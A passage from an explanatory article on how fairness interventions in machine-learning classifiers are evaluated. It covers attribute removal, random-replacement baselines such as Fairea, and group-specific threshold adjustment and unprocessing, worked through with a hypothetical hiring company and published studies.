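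Monjezi and colleagues then asked whether the effect would survive small changes to the data. For each dataset, they inferred causal graphs, which are diagrams of which features influence which. The data often don't determine the direction of an arrow, for example between sex and occupation, so several graphs fit equally well. They generated artificial datasets from these graphs and searched for pairs on which removal had very different effects. With decision trees, removal raised the gap by 6 points on one version of Adult and lowered it by 6 on another (the paper's text and table give different figures for Adult). When they also varied the share of people with high incomes, the gap under logistic regression rose by 24 points on one version and fell by 26 on another. Because the search looks for extremes, these numbers show how far the effect can vary but are a poor guide to its usual size.

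Some of the large falls in the gap in that study are weak evidence in favour of removal. In one artificial version of Adult, the gap fell by 47 points, but the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of favourable predictions that are correct, fell by 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A loss of that size suggests that the model had stopped identifying most of the people with high incomes, which would leave little room for the groups to differ.

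Removing proxies as well lowers accuracy more predictably. On Adult, Kamiran and Calders found that each further deletion typically reduced both the gap and the accuracy, and almost all of their own methods dominated the resulting models. When Cornacchia and colleagues cut Adult down to six features, all seven ordinary base models became less accurate, with logistic regression dropping from 81.0% to 73.7%. The equal opportunity difference fell for four of the models and rose for three. None of the models in this comparison used sex, so the figures measure only the effect of deleting proxies.

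Removing the protected attribute can make a model less fair when the same feature value means different things in different groups. Suppose the hypothetical company's applicants from group B tend to have less work experience because many of them trained later, and five years' experience in group B indicates the same suitability as eight in group A. A model can learn this difference if group is one of its inputs. Otherwise it has to treat five years' experience the same way for everyone, and if most of the training records come from group A, it will pass over suitable people from group B.

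### Baseline or intervention

Removing the protected attribute, also called suppression or unawareness, is an intervention by any ordinary definition, since a developer does it to reduce a gap. It is also so easy that researchers treat it as a baseline a serious method should beat, though only about a tenth of evaluations include it. *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a tutorial from FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, treats removal as an intervention. Its baseline is a model trained on all available inputs, including protected attributes, and it calls removal "the naive fairness-aware approach". *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) instead uses removal as the baseline for its own technique.

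The disagreement matters because papers don't always label their models clearly. In many, the "original" model already excludes the protected attribute, so the same kind of model can be the original in one paper and an intervention in another. The model that Lipton and colleagues call unconstrained, for example, uses only the non-sensitive features, while the untreated model of Kamiran and Calders includes sex.

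On Adult, the choice of baseline would make little difference to the demographic parity result for a decision tree, since the two gaps are 16.48% and 16.65%. On the Dutch census, it would change the conclusion. A method that reduced the gap to 15% would improve on the model with sex as an input by 19.9 percentage points, but on the model without it by only 2.9. Removing sex from the inputs would account for the other 17 points. Reporting both models shows how much each step contributes.

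### Access in training and at decision time

Methods also differ in when they require data on a person's group, and a comparison that ignores this can unfairly favor the method with more information.

| Method | Attribute needed in training | Attribute needed at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | No | No |
| Reweighing, exponentiated gradient reduction | Yes | No |
| Original model with the attribute as an input | Yes | Yes |
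| Separate threshold for each group | Yes, to set the thresholds | Yes |

All of them need the attribute in the test set, because nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which.

Kamiran and Calders would ideally keep the protected attribute out of the decision. They argue that it is contradictory to use sex explicitly when the aim is to make decisions that don't depend on it, and that a developer may be legally accountable for a model that favours a group to offset a bias against that group. They therefore treat rules that use the attribute at decision time as "top-lines", a theoretical ceiling for methods that lack it. In practice the attribute may make little difference, since their methods gave very similar results on Adult with and without sex available for prediction.

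A developer who lacks the attribute at decision time might predict it from the other features and equalise outcomes between the predicted groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) includes a proof that this can fail. In symbols, with Ŝ for the more likely group given a person's features,

f(X) independent of Ŝ does not imply f(X) independent of S

For example, suppose that 90% of applicants with one qualification are men, as are 60% of those with another. The best guess of gender from qualification is "man" for every applicant, so there is only one predicted group and no gap in selection rates between predicted groups. But a company that selects everyone with the first qualification and nobody with the second will still select men at a higher rate than women.

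### The argument against indirect use

Methods that use the attribute in training but not at decision time are popular partly because of the law. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating against people because of a protected characteristic. Courts distinguish disparate treatment, which includes decisions explicitly based on such a characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. A developer who adds the attribute to the inputs to reduce disparate impact may be committing disparate treatment. European law can be just as strict about explicit use. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite evidence of higher accident rates among male drivers.

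Lipton and colleagues call the training-only methods "disparate learning processes" and argue that they avoid explicit use of the protected attribute in form only. To equalise selection rates without being given anyone's group, a model has to favour people whose other features resemble those of the disadvantaged group. It therefore closes the gap using the same proxies that preserve it when the attribute is simply removed. If the proxies reveal group membership completely, the model can treat the groups differently just as if the attribute were an input. If they reveal it only in part, some of the benefit goes to people outside the disadvantaged group who resemble its members, while members who lack those features miss out.

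Their first demonstration uses 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for the men and 5 for the women. The women also tended to have longer hair. A training-only method nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the company would previously have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the company would have turned down.

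Real features can have the same effect. Lipton and colleagues took the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science and relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, to simulate past discrimination. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. The training-only method changed 43 admissions in the test data to rejections, including those of 5 women, the group it was supposed to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a method could create incentives that reinforce the division it was meant to reduce, because it would favour applicants to fields that more women already choose, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to fields like machine learning.

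There is also a mathematical argument about accuracy. Let d be 1 if a rule selects a person and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that the person is a positive, given both X and S. Then

accuracy = P(Y = 0) + 2 × E[d × (p − 0.5)]

where E is the average over everyone. Each selected person contributes p − 0.5, so for any fixed share of selections in each group, the most accurate rule takes the people with the highest p in that group. This amounts to a separate threshold for each group. A rule that selects the same shares without using S either picks exactly the same people or replaces somebody with a higher p by somebody with a lower one, so it can never be more accurate.

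On Adult, the ordinary model selected women at 31% of the rate for men. The training-only method reached 29%, slightly worse, and group thresholds reached 52.9% at the same accuracy. On a dataset of customers leaving a company, where the protected attribute was marital status, the ordinary model reached 49%, the training-only method 84%, and group thresholds about 100%.

The proof assumes that the developer knows p exactly, but in practice p must be estimated, and unrepresentative data can make the estimates poor. The proof also covers only selection rates, not equal opportunity. The legal conclusion is even less certain. Lipton and colleagues contend that a model which reconstructs the attribute should be no less legally suspect than one that uses it openly, since disparate treatment includes intentional discrimination through proxies. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, which Kamiran and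 Calders quote, likewise covers treatment based on a characteristic that "appertains generally" to one sex. But this shows only that hidden use may also be unlawful, not that open use is lawful. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of treating groups differently is debated and that in some settings it may itself be discrimination.

An organisation that cannot lawfully use the protected attribute at decision time, or doesn't record it, needs to know whether a training-only method beats suppression, and which such method does so with the smallest loss of accuracy. Learning that group thresholds are more accurate doesn't help it, because it can't use them. An organisation that is free to use the attribute has no reason to accept a training-only method that performs worse than group thresholds.

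## Random and constant classifiers

Constant and random classifiers are cruder baselines than suppression, because they aren't designed to treat anyone fairly. A random baseline overwrites some or all of a model's predictions without using any information about the people concerned. Like a constant classifier, it reduces the gap between groups by making the model less accurate. Comparing an intervention with either baseline shows how much of the intervention's reduction in the gap could have come from lost accuracy alone.

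### Classifiers with no gap

A classifier that rejects everyone selects nobody from any group, whether suitable or not. In symbols, for every group s and true label y,

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = y) = 0

A constant classifier makes the same decision for everyone. Its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all 1 in both groups if it accepts everyone, and all 0 if it rejects everyone, so the gap between the groups is zero on all three measures.

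A lottery that gives everyone the same chance q of selection also has no gap on average, since all three rates equal q in both groups. On a small test set, though, its measured gap will usually differ from zero. If the hypothetical company tossed a coin for each of its 1,000 applicants, the equal opportunity difference would average about 7 points in absolute value, because only 40 of the suitable applicants belong to group B. The company's retrained model has a smaller gap of 6.0 points.

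The constant classifier is also more accurate than the random one. Rejecting all 1,000 applicants gives an accuracy of 78%, since 780 of them are unsuitable, while tossing a coin gives 50%. A company that rejects everyone removes the whole gap and loses only 9 points of accuracy compared with its original model. If a paper reports only that the gap shrank, its method may have moved the model most of the way towards such a classifier.

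### The line that random replacement traces

A developer can also go part of the way. Suppose the company overwrites each prediction with probability p, always using the same label c (0 for a rejection, 1 for an invitation). The selection rate in each group becomes

new rate = (1 − p) × old rate + p × c

The last term is the same for both groups, so it disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

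new gap = (1 − p) × old gap

The draw ignores the true labels as well, so true positive rates and false positive rates follow the same rule. As for accuracy, the predictions that survive are right as often as the original model's, and the overwritten ones are right as often as the constant classifier's:

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × original accuracy + p × constant classifier's accuracy

The table shows the result for the company when the replacement label is a rejection.

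| Share replaced | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 20 points | 16.7 points |
| 25% | 84.75% | 15 points | 12.5 points |
| 50% | 82.5% | 10 points | 8.3 points |
| 75% | 80.25% | 5 points | 4.2 points |
| 100% | 78.0% | 0 points | 0 points |

Accuracy and the gap both change in proportion to p, so these models lie on a straight line between the original model and the constant classifier. The accuracy on the line at any given gap is

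constant accuracy + (original accuracy − constant accuracy) × gap / original gap

Now suppose an intervention halves the company's demographic parity difference to 10 points and has an accuracy of 81%. Replacing a random half of the original model's predictions gives the same gap with an accuracy of 82.5%, so on these two measures the intervention is worse than random replacement. A comparison with the original model alone would miss this, because losing 6 points of accuracy to reduce the gap by 10 points looks reasonable.

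The retrained model passes the same test. At an equal opportunity difference of 6.0 points, its accuracy is 85.5%, above the line's 81.2%, so its smaller gap is not just a side effect of lost accuracy.

The line does not show who gains from an intervention. Replacing half the predictions with rejections cuts group B's invitations from 28 to 14. Another intervention with the same 10-point gap and an accuracy of 81% might leave group A's selection rate at 27% and raise group B's to 17%, giving group B 68 invitations. This intervention falls below the line, but applicants from group B could reasonably prefer it.

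### How Fairea uses the line

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, turned random replacement into a benchmark for fairness interventions. It has three steps.

Fairea first draws the line. It replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the majority label, the more common one in the data, and measures the accuracy and the gap. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, then joins the ten points to the original model's point. Individual draws vary, so the line has to be an average. Chen and colleagues trained each original model 50 times and repeated every level of replacement 50 times for each training run.

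The second step places the intervention in one of five regions.

| Region | Accuracy compared with the original model | Gap compared with the original model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Smaller | Any |
| Good trade-off | Lower | Smaller | Above the line |
| Poor trade-off | Lower | Smaller | Below the line |
| Inverted trade-off | Higher | Larger | Any |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Larger | Any |

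An intervention passes if it falls in the win-win or good region. The line only separates good trade-offs from poor ones. The other three regions depend entirely on the comparison with the original model.

The third step gives each good trade-off a score. Fairea draws one vertical and one horizontal segment from the intervention's point to the line, and the score is the area they enclose. If the line is straight, this is a right-angled triangle. Applied to the company's three alternatives, with equal opportunity as the fairness measure, it gives these scores:

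| Model | Accuracy above the line | Area, in squared points |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for B slightly lower | 3.9 points | 13.7 |
| Retrained model | 4.3 points | 16.8 |
| Threshold for B much lower | 7.6 points | 52.8 |

All the triangles have the same shape, so ranking by area is the same as ranking by height above the line. This puts the retrained model ahead of the slightly lower threshold, although neither dominates the other. The score can rank them only because it assumes a fixed trade-off between accuracy and fairness, given by the slope of the line. For the company, it treats a one-point reduction in the gap as equivalent to 0.54 points of accuracy. That is how much accuracy random rejection loses for each point it takes off the gap, and the company has no particular reason to weigh accuracy against fairness at the same rate.

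### How interventions compare with the line

Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied interventions in this way and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 34% of cases, the intervention lowered accuracy and widened the gap. In another 15%, the gap shrank, but the trade-off was worse than that of random replacement. The results in the accompanying code repository, *Fairea* by maxhort, cover three base models (logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines) and 50 random training-test splits of each dataset.

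Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They took 15 methods from AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, counting versions that target different metrics as separate methods, and added two from software engineering research. They applied these 17 methods to eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with one protected attribute. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a survey of medical care in the United States. They used seven base models, four of them neural networks. One method could handle only six of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model, and they ran each one 50 times.

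They measured performance in 11 ways, including accuracy, precision (the share of predictions of a given label that are correct) and recall (the share of people with a given label whom the model identifies). On average, performance fell significantly in 53% of the combinations, ranging from 42% to 66% depending on the metric. The figure for accuracy was 66%. In 42% of the combinations, the fall was both significant and large.

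The methods improved fairness significantly in an average of 46% of the combinations. The figure was 59% for the demographic parity difference, 52% for the equal opportunity difference, 50% for the average of the two equalized odds gaps and 24% for the gap in error rates. Only 7 of the 17 methods improved fairness significantly in more than half of their tests.

The gap needs a second measure beside it, because a ranking by gap alone would have put learned fair representations at or near the top despite its effect on performance. The method improved fairness in 71% of the tests, more often than any other, but caused a large and significant loss of performance in 89%. *MirrorFair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later compared 15 interventions with Fairea's line on the same datasets. Learned fair representations fell below the line in 33% of cases, the highest share of any intervention,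 which means that random replacement offered a better trade-off in those cases.

Using Fairea's regions, Chen and colleagues also found that interventions worsened both performance and fairness in 25% of cases. A method that did nothing could produce a similar figure, because the 25% counts single runs, each compared with the average original model, whereas the 53% and 46% come from significance tests on 50 runs. Such a method would have lower accuracy than that average about half the time and a larger gap about half the time. If the two varied independently, it would land in the lose-lose region in about 25% of runs and in the win-win region equally often. The differences between methods are more informative than the overall 25%. Reweighing was in the lose-lose region in 12% of cases, while one version of calibrated equalized odds, a postprocessing method that changes some predictions at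 random, was there in 68%.

The best method depended on how results were counted. Reweighing most often achieved a win-win or good trade-off, in 77% of cases (27% win-win and 50% good). But when methods were compared by their average result in each scenario, using the area to separate good trade-offs, reweighing led in only 13% of scenarios. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then searches for settings that balance performance and fairness, led in 30%, more than any other method. Ties count for every method involved, so even the 30% overstates how often Fairway led outright.

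No method was best in every scenario. Optimized preprocessing, which alters features and labels in the training data, was best in 77% of scenarios for COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none for Adult or German Credit. Results also depended on whether a method was evaluated on the fairness metric it targeted. The version of reject option classification that targets demographic parity worsened both accuracy and the demographic parity gap in 1.3% of cases, but worsened both accuracy and the average equalized odds gap in 22.6%.

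### What sets the height of the bar

The line exists only for measures on which a constant classifier has a small gap. The difference in error rates is not one of these measures. If the company rejects everyone, it makes the wrong decision for 30% of group A and 10% of group B, a difference of 20 points. The original model's error rates, 17% and 7%, differ by only 10. Random replacement therefore lowers accuracy and also widens this gap, so there is no trade-off to compare with. Chen and colleagues had to leave the error rate difference out of their Fairea results for this reason. The same problem can arise with the accuracy gap that Tan and colleagues used in NH-Fair, because a difference in accuracy is a difference in error rates.

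The baseline also depends on the performance metric. Macro-recall is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that a model identifies, and it is always 50% for a constant classifier. Replacing half of the company's predictions with rejections lowers accuracy by 4.5 points but macro-recall by 14.3 points, from 78.6% to 64.3%. An intervention that halves the gap has to lose less than that to beat the baseline, which is much easier when performance is measured by macro-recall. Consistent with this, interventions beat the baseline in 42% of cases when Chen and colleagues combined accuracy with the average equalized odds gap, and in 59% when they combined macro-recall with demographic parity.

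Then there is the replacement label. The maxhort repository includes results for three choices: always 0, always 1 and a random label. For the company, replacing half the predictions always brings the demographic parity difference down to 10 points, but the accuracy depends on the label:

| Replacement label | Accuracy at a 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| Rejection | 82.5% |
| Coin toss | 68.5% |
| Invitation | 54.5% |

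The intervention with 81% accuracy fails against the first baseline and easily passes against the other two. Fairea's choice of the majority label is the strictest for accuracy, since no other fixed or random label is right more often. However, its effect on favourable predictions depends on the dataset. Replacing predictions with the majority label removes favourable predictions in the Adult data, where most people have the unfavourable label, but adds them in German Credit, where 70% have good credit.

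How strict the bar is also depends on the size of the majority. If most people share a label, a constant classifier is nearly as accurate as a trained model, and random replacement lowers accuracy very little. The next table shows this loss, calculated from the accuracies that Xiao and colleagues report for logistic regression in the MirrorFair study.

| Dataset | Share with the majority label | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy lost by halving the gap at random |
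|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 54.5% | 67% | About 6 points |
| Adult | 75.2% | 85% | About 5 points |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 75% | About 2.5 points |
| Medical survey | 82.8% | 86% | About 1.5 points |
| Bank marketing | 87.3% | 90% | About 1.5 points |

An intervention that halves the gap and lowers accuracy by 3 points would beat the baseline on COMPAS and Adult but not on the other three datasets. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on the bank data, but it is not the whole reason. In the MirrorFair study, the disparate impact remover, which adjusts feature values so that they differ less between groups, beat the baseline in 100% of cases on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute and in only 7% on the bank data. But it also beat the baseline in 90% of cases on the medical survey, where random replacement reduces accuracy almost as little as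 it does on the bank data.

Finally, the line starts at the original model, so a badly trained original model makes the line easier to beat. Suppose the company had stopped tuning early and its original model had the same gap but an accuracy of 84%. The line would then require an accuracy of 80.2% instead of 81.2% at an equal opportunity difference of 6.0 points. More importantly, the retrained model would be more accurate than the original and would count as a win-win. Chen and colleagues trained their logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest models with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which may have inflated the number of wins in their study.

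### Newer methods and the same bar

Researchers still use Fairea as a standard test. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied it to groups defined by several protected attributes at once, such as non-white women, with 30 pairs of fairness and performance measures. The derivation also holds for such groups, because replacement shrinks the difference between the highest and lowest rates by the same factor, 1 − p.

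Newer methods beat Fairea's baseline far more often than the 12 methods that Fairea first tested. In the MirrorFair study, MAAT, which averages the predictions of one model trained for performance and another trained for fairness, beat the baseline in 88% of cases. MirrorFair, which combines the original model's predictions with those of a second model trained on data in which everyone's protected attribute is flipped, beat it in 93%. An earlier method, from *FITNESS* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2023), alters selected training records to weaken the link between the protected attribute and the label. It beat the baseline in 96.7% of cases.

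These rates don't hold when the test conditions change. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced Correlation Tuning, which marks some training records of privileged people with favourable labels as belonging to the unprivileged group. The paper compared it with five existing methods, including MirrorFair.

| Study | Tasks | Base models | Share of cases that clear the bar |
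|---|---|---|---|
| *FITNESS* (2023) | 8 | 3 | FITNESS 96.7% |
| *MirrorFair* (2024) | 8 | 4 | MirrorFair 93%, MAAT 88%, reweighing 78% |
| *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) | 10 | 6 | Correlation Tuning 79.9%, MirrorFair 76.7%, LTDD 61.9% |

MirrorFair fell from 93% to 76.7%. The 2025 study dropped German Credit and the bank data, added credit card records and a second year of the medical survey, and included two forms of gradient boosting among its base models. It also ran each test 20 times instead of 50. With so many changes, no single one clearly explains the fall. The table therefore doesn't show that FITNESS is better than Correlation Tuning, and neither of the later studies included FITNESS. The developers of the best-performing method in each study also ran that study, and all three studies have the same first author.

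Even within one study, the share of cases above the baseline is a poor measure of how good a method is. Reweighing, a simple method from 2011, reached 78% in the MirrorFair study. MAAT and MirrorFair were only five points apart, but Xiao and colleagues report that MirrorFair had the best trade-off in 83% of scenarios, against 8% for the strongest existing method. In the 2025 study, the top two methods were about three points apart. Adequate methods usually beat the baseline, so it can't separate them from good ones. The group thresholds that already beat the company's retrained model are a stronger test. Falling below the baseline in repeated runs is still a serious failure for an intervention, since the developer could get a better trade-off by overwriting predictions at random.

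## Threshold adjustment as a baseline, and comparison on equal terms

A developer can keep the original model's scores and set a separate threshold for each group, choosing the thresholds that lose the least accuracy. The method dates from 2016, and according to Cruz and Hardt it prompted hundreds of papers that claim to improve on it. They tested those claims on more than ten thousand models and found no method that beat well-chosen thresholds. They also identified two ways earlier comparisons had disadvantaged thresholds.

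### How thresholds equalise error rates

A group's ROC curve plots the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) that a score gives for that group at each threshold. To satisfy equal opportunity, the developer only has to pick a point at the same height on each group's curve. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups have to be at the same point, and their curves may not cross at a useful one.

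Hardt and colleagues got around this with randomization. If a weighted coin toss decides which of two thresholds applies to a person, the group's expected rates lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its curve. Randomizing this way can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, where selection is no better than random. Both groups can reach the rates in the overlap of their two regions, and the best choice is always on the overlap's upper-left edge. That edge follows whichever curve is lower, so neither group can have better rates than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

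In the hypothetical company, group A has a true positive rate of 66.7% and a false positive rate of 10%. With the much lower threshold, group B's rates are 67.5% and 6.9%, both better than group A's. The equalized odds violation is 3.1 points and overall accuracy is 86.0%. To remove this violation without changing group A's decisions, the company has to make group B's decisions worse. It can accept and reject some of B's applicants at random until it invites 36 unsuitable people instead of 25, and slightly fewer suitable ones. Overall accuracy then falls to 84.9%.

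### Why thresholds looked like a weak baseline

Cruz and Hardt suspect that researchers assumed threshold adjustment was suboptimal because it is so simple. There was also a theoretical reason, since Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a model after training can be "highly suboptimal" and concluded that developers need to build fairness into training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still states that in-processing methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because they optimise both together, and it presents the main advantage of postprocessing as avoiding retraining.

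A simple and fast algorithm finds the thresholds for exact equality, but popular software packages had no efficient way to find the best thresholds for approximate equality. Partly for this reason, researchers usually ran postprocessing at a gap of zero and compared it with methods that left a gap.

Suppose the false positive rates of the company's retrained model differ less between groups than its true positive rates do. Its equalized odds violation is then the gap in true positive rates, which is 6.0 points.

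| Model | Equalized odds violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds, exact equality | 0 points | 84.9% |
| Retrained model | 6.0 points | 85.5% |
| Group thresholds, gap of up to 6 points allowed | 6.0 points | 86.5% |

When both methods are allowed to leave the same gap, postprocessing with adjusted thresholds is one point more accurate than retraining. A paper that reported only the first two rows, where the gaps differ, could conclude that retraining preserves more accuracy. The company gets the result in the last row by applying the slightly lower threshold to about two-thirds of group B's applicants, chosen at random, and the much lower threshold to the rest.

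Some newer work fixes the relaxation level in advance. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) sets a limit of 0.05 on the disparities it controls in one set of results and 0.10 in another, and marks whether each result meets the limit within two standard deviations.

### Comparing methods with different base models

The other error Cruz and Hardt identified is comparing methods whose underlying models differ in accuracy. Suppose the company's original model is a logistic regression and a new in-processing method uses gradient boosting.

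| Method | Base model | Equalized odds violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Logistic regression | 6.0 points | 86.5% |
| New method | Gradient boosting | 6.0 points | 87.5% |
| Group thresholds | Gradient boosting | 6.0 points | 88.0% |

At the same relaxation level, the new method is one point more accurate than threshold adjustment on logistic regression, but half a point less accurate than threshold adjustment on gradient boosting. Its apparent advantage came from the better base model, and the intervention itself reduced accuracy more than necessary.

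Matching the base models can be hard. An in-processing method may change training so much that the resulting model has no clear untreated counterpart, and even when both models use the same learning algorithm, one may have had better settings. Cruz and Hardt solve this by recovering an unconstrained model from the treated one.

### Unprocessing

Postprocessing at relaxation level r means choosing the decision rule for each group that makes the fewest errors, subject to the r-relaxed equalized odds constraint. For every pair of groups a and b,

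max over y in {0, 1} of |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b, Y = y)| ≤ r

The left-hand side is the equalized odds violation for the two groups, so r = 0 requires exact equality and r = 0.05 allows gaps of up to 5 percentage points.

The search is easy because the unknowns are only two rates per group. The quantity to minimise is the overall error rate:

sum over groups s of [P(S = s, Y = 0) × FPR of s + P(S = s, Y = 1) × (1 − TPR of s)]

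Each group's pair of rates must lie in the region its ROC curve allows. The error rate and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software usually solves in seconds. Relaxing the constraint can also remove the need for randomized decisions. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality required randomization, but at r = 0.05 a fixed threshold for each group was optimal.

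Unprocessing is the same optimization with no constraint, which Cruz and Hardt write as r = ∞. The developer takes the scores of a model produced by a fairness method and finds the thresholds that maximize its accuracy, however large the gap becomes. If unprocessing the new method in the table gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the company's original model, the company would know that the new method has better scores. It could then postprocess those scores to a gap of 6 points and check whether this does better than the method alone.

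Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated by group, meaning that in each group, about 60% of people with a score of 0.6 are positive. If false positives and false negatives count equally, the best threshold for such scores is 0.5 in every group, which is usually the threshold the model already uses. On the income data, the treated models had high accuracy and large gaps after unprocessing, similar to the untreated models.

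Thresholds must also be chosen for the same objective before and after the intervention. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) compared models at their default threshold with postprocessed versions that maximised balanced accuracy (also called macro-recall). On loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the constraint nearly equalised the predicted default rates of the lowest and highest income groups. But for gradient boosting, it raised the predicted rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers default. Narla notes that the change of objective may account for part of this, and that separating the two effects would require a model that maximises balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint. Unprocessing with that objective would produce such a model.

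### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt combined four base models (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five interventions. Learned fair representations, the correlation remover and exponentiated gradient reduction work with all four models. The first two change the data, and the correlation remover does so by removing the features' correlation with the protected attribute. Grid search reduction works with three of the models, and FairGBM, a constrained form of gradient boosting, works only with its own base model. Including the four untreated models, this gives 20 combinations.

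The main tests used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The protected attribute was race, in four groups. For each task, the procedure had five steps:

1. Train every pairing with 50 randomly chosen settings, which gives 1,000 models, on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 models on a validation set, a separate 20% of the records.
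3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Postprocess that model on the validation set at every relaxation level from zero up to its own violation, in steps of one point.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 models, as originally trained, on the remaining 20%.

The last step needs fresh records because the model that scores best out of 1,000 on one set of data probably does so partly by luck. Cruz and Hardt repeated the experiment with only the two largest racial groups, and ran it once on a medical survey. They ran 11 experiments in total, using 11,000 models.

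In all 11, the single postprocessed model dominated or matched every other model at every relaxation level, within 95% confidence intervals. Of the interventions, exponentiated gradient reduction and FairGBM had the best trade-offs, while learned fair representations achieved small gaps only by losing a lot of accuracy.

The selected model was not always an untreated one.

| Task | Records | Source of the selected scores |
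|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting, no intervention |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting, no intervention |
| Travel time to work | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search reduction |

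On three of the five tasks, the scores behind the most accurate model came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt take this as evidence that the method helped by finding more accurate scores, since unprocessing it would otherwise not have produced the most accurate model. But the result may simply reflect how many of the models came from interventions. Of the 300 models that used gradient boosting, 250 did, so one of these would usually come first even if the interventions did nothing for accuracy.

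Some interventions may also have benefited from more computing time. Exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting on the income task, and on other tasks it and grid search reduction took ten to a hundred times as long. A developer with that much time could try many more settings of the plain model. The extra time could explain the result for change of address, but it's a weaker explanation for the correlation remover, whose training time was of the same order as the plain model's.

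### How far the result reaches

Some of the 11 experiments are more informative than others. With two racial groups, the most accurate model had a violation below 1 point on the employment and change-of-address tasks, so there was almost no violation for any method to reduce. On the medical survey, which has about 49,000 records, the confidence intervals were wide, which makes it easier for thresholds to appear to match a better competitor. The large tasks with four groups provide the strongest evidence. On the income task, the most accurate model had a violation of 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

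The result concerns equalized odds, so it doesn't establish that threshold adjustment is equally hard to beat on other measures. It also covers only five interventions, chosen partly because they had usable open-source code. The experiment did not include more recent methods such as MAAT and MirrorFair, which did well against random replacement. Anyone who proposes such a method can run the same test by unprocessing it.

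*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), the closest thing to a replication from that year, supports the ranking in a different setting. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained three kinds of classifier on artificial records made with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the data reveal little about any one person. They used four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Two postprocessing methods, reject option classification and equalized odds postprocessing, were often on or near the Pareto frontier. Reweighing reduced gaps reliably but often made predictions worse, while exponentiated gradient reduction preserved performance but closed less of the gap. The contrast between these last two methods is hard to interpret, because a method that leaves a larger gap is working at a looser relaxation level.

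### Why good scores are enough

A theorem from Hardt and colleagues makes the experimental result less surprising. They proved that the most accurate classifier satisfying equalized odds needs only a person's group and ideal score, which is the person's true probability of being positive given their features and group.

The proof starts from any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however complicated. Before it decides about a person, we replace that person's features with those of a random person with the same group and ideal score. Among people who share both, the features contain no further information about the true label, so the swap leaves the classifier's error rates in each group unchanged on average. The decision now depends only on the score and the group, so the developer can find an equally good rule by postprocessing, and training with a fairness constraint can't improve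 on it.

Real scores are only estimates, so Hardt and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy an imperfect score can cost:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

Here d is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between a group's true or false positive rate under the estimated score and the same rate under the ideal score. If no rate is ever off by more than 1 point, the error rate is at most 2.8 points above the best possible.

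This bound is reassuring in theory but loose for comparing methods, since the company's retrained model and its group thresholds differ by only one point. Nobody can measure d either, because nobody knows the ideal score. The theorem explains why thresholds should do well when the scores are good, but experiments have to test whether the scores are good enough on a given dataset.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, give a similar bound that depends on the average error of the scores. For demographic parity with known groups, if the scores differ from the true probabilities by 1 percentage point on average, accuracy falls by at most 2 points. They also find that score errors matter more as the permitted gap gets smaller. This gives another reason why accuracy often drops quickly as a postprocessed model approaches exact equality.

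### When the scores are not good enough

Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where postprocessing fails badly. In their example, half of all people have a positive label. Group membership and one other feature both predict the label, but membership predicts it slightly better. Suppose membership matches the label for 90% of people, the feature matches it for 80%, and the two are independent given the label.

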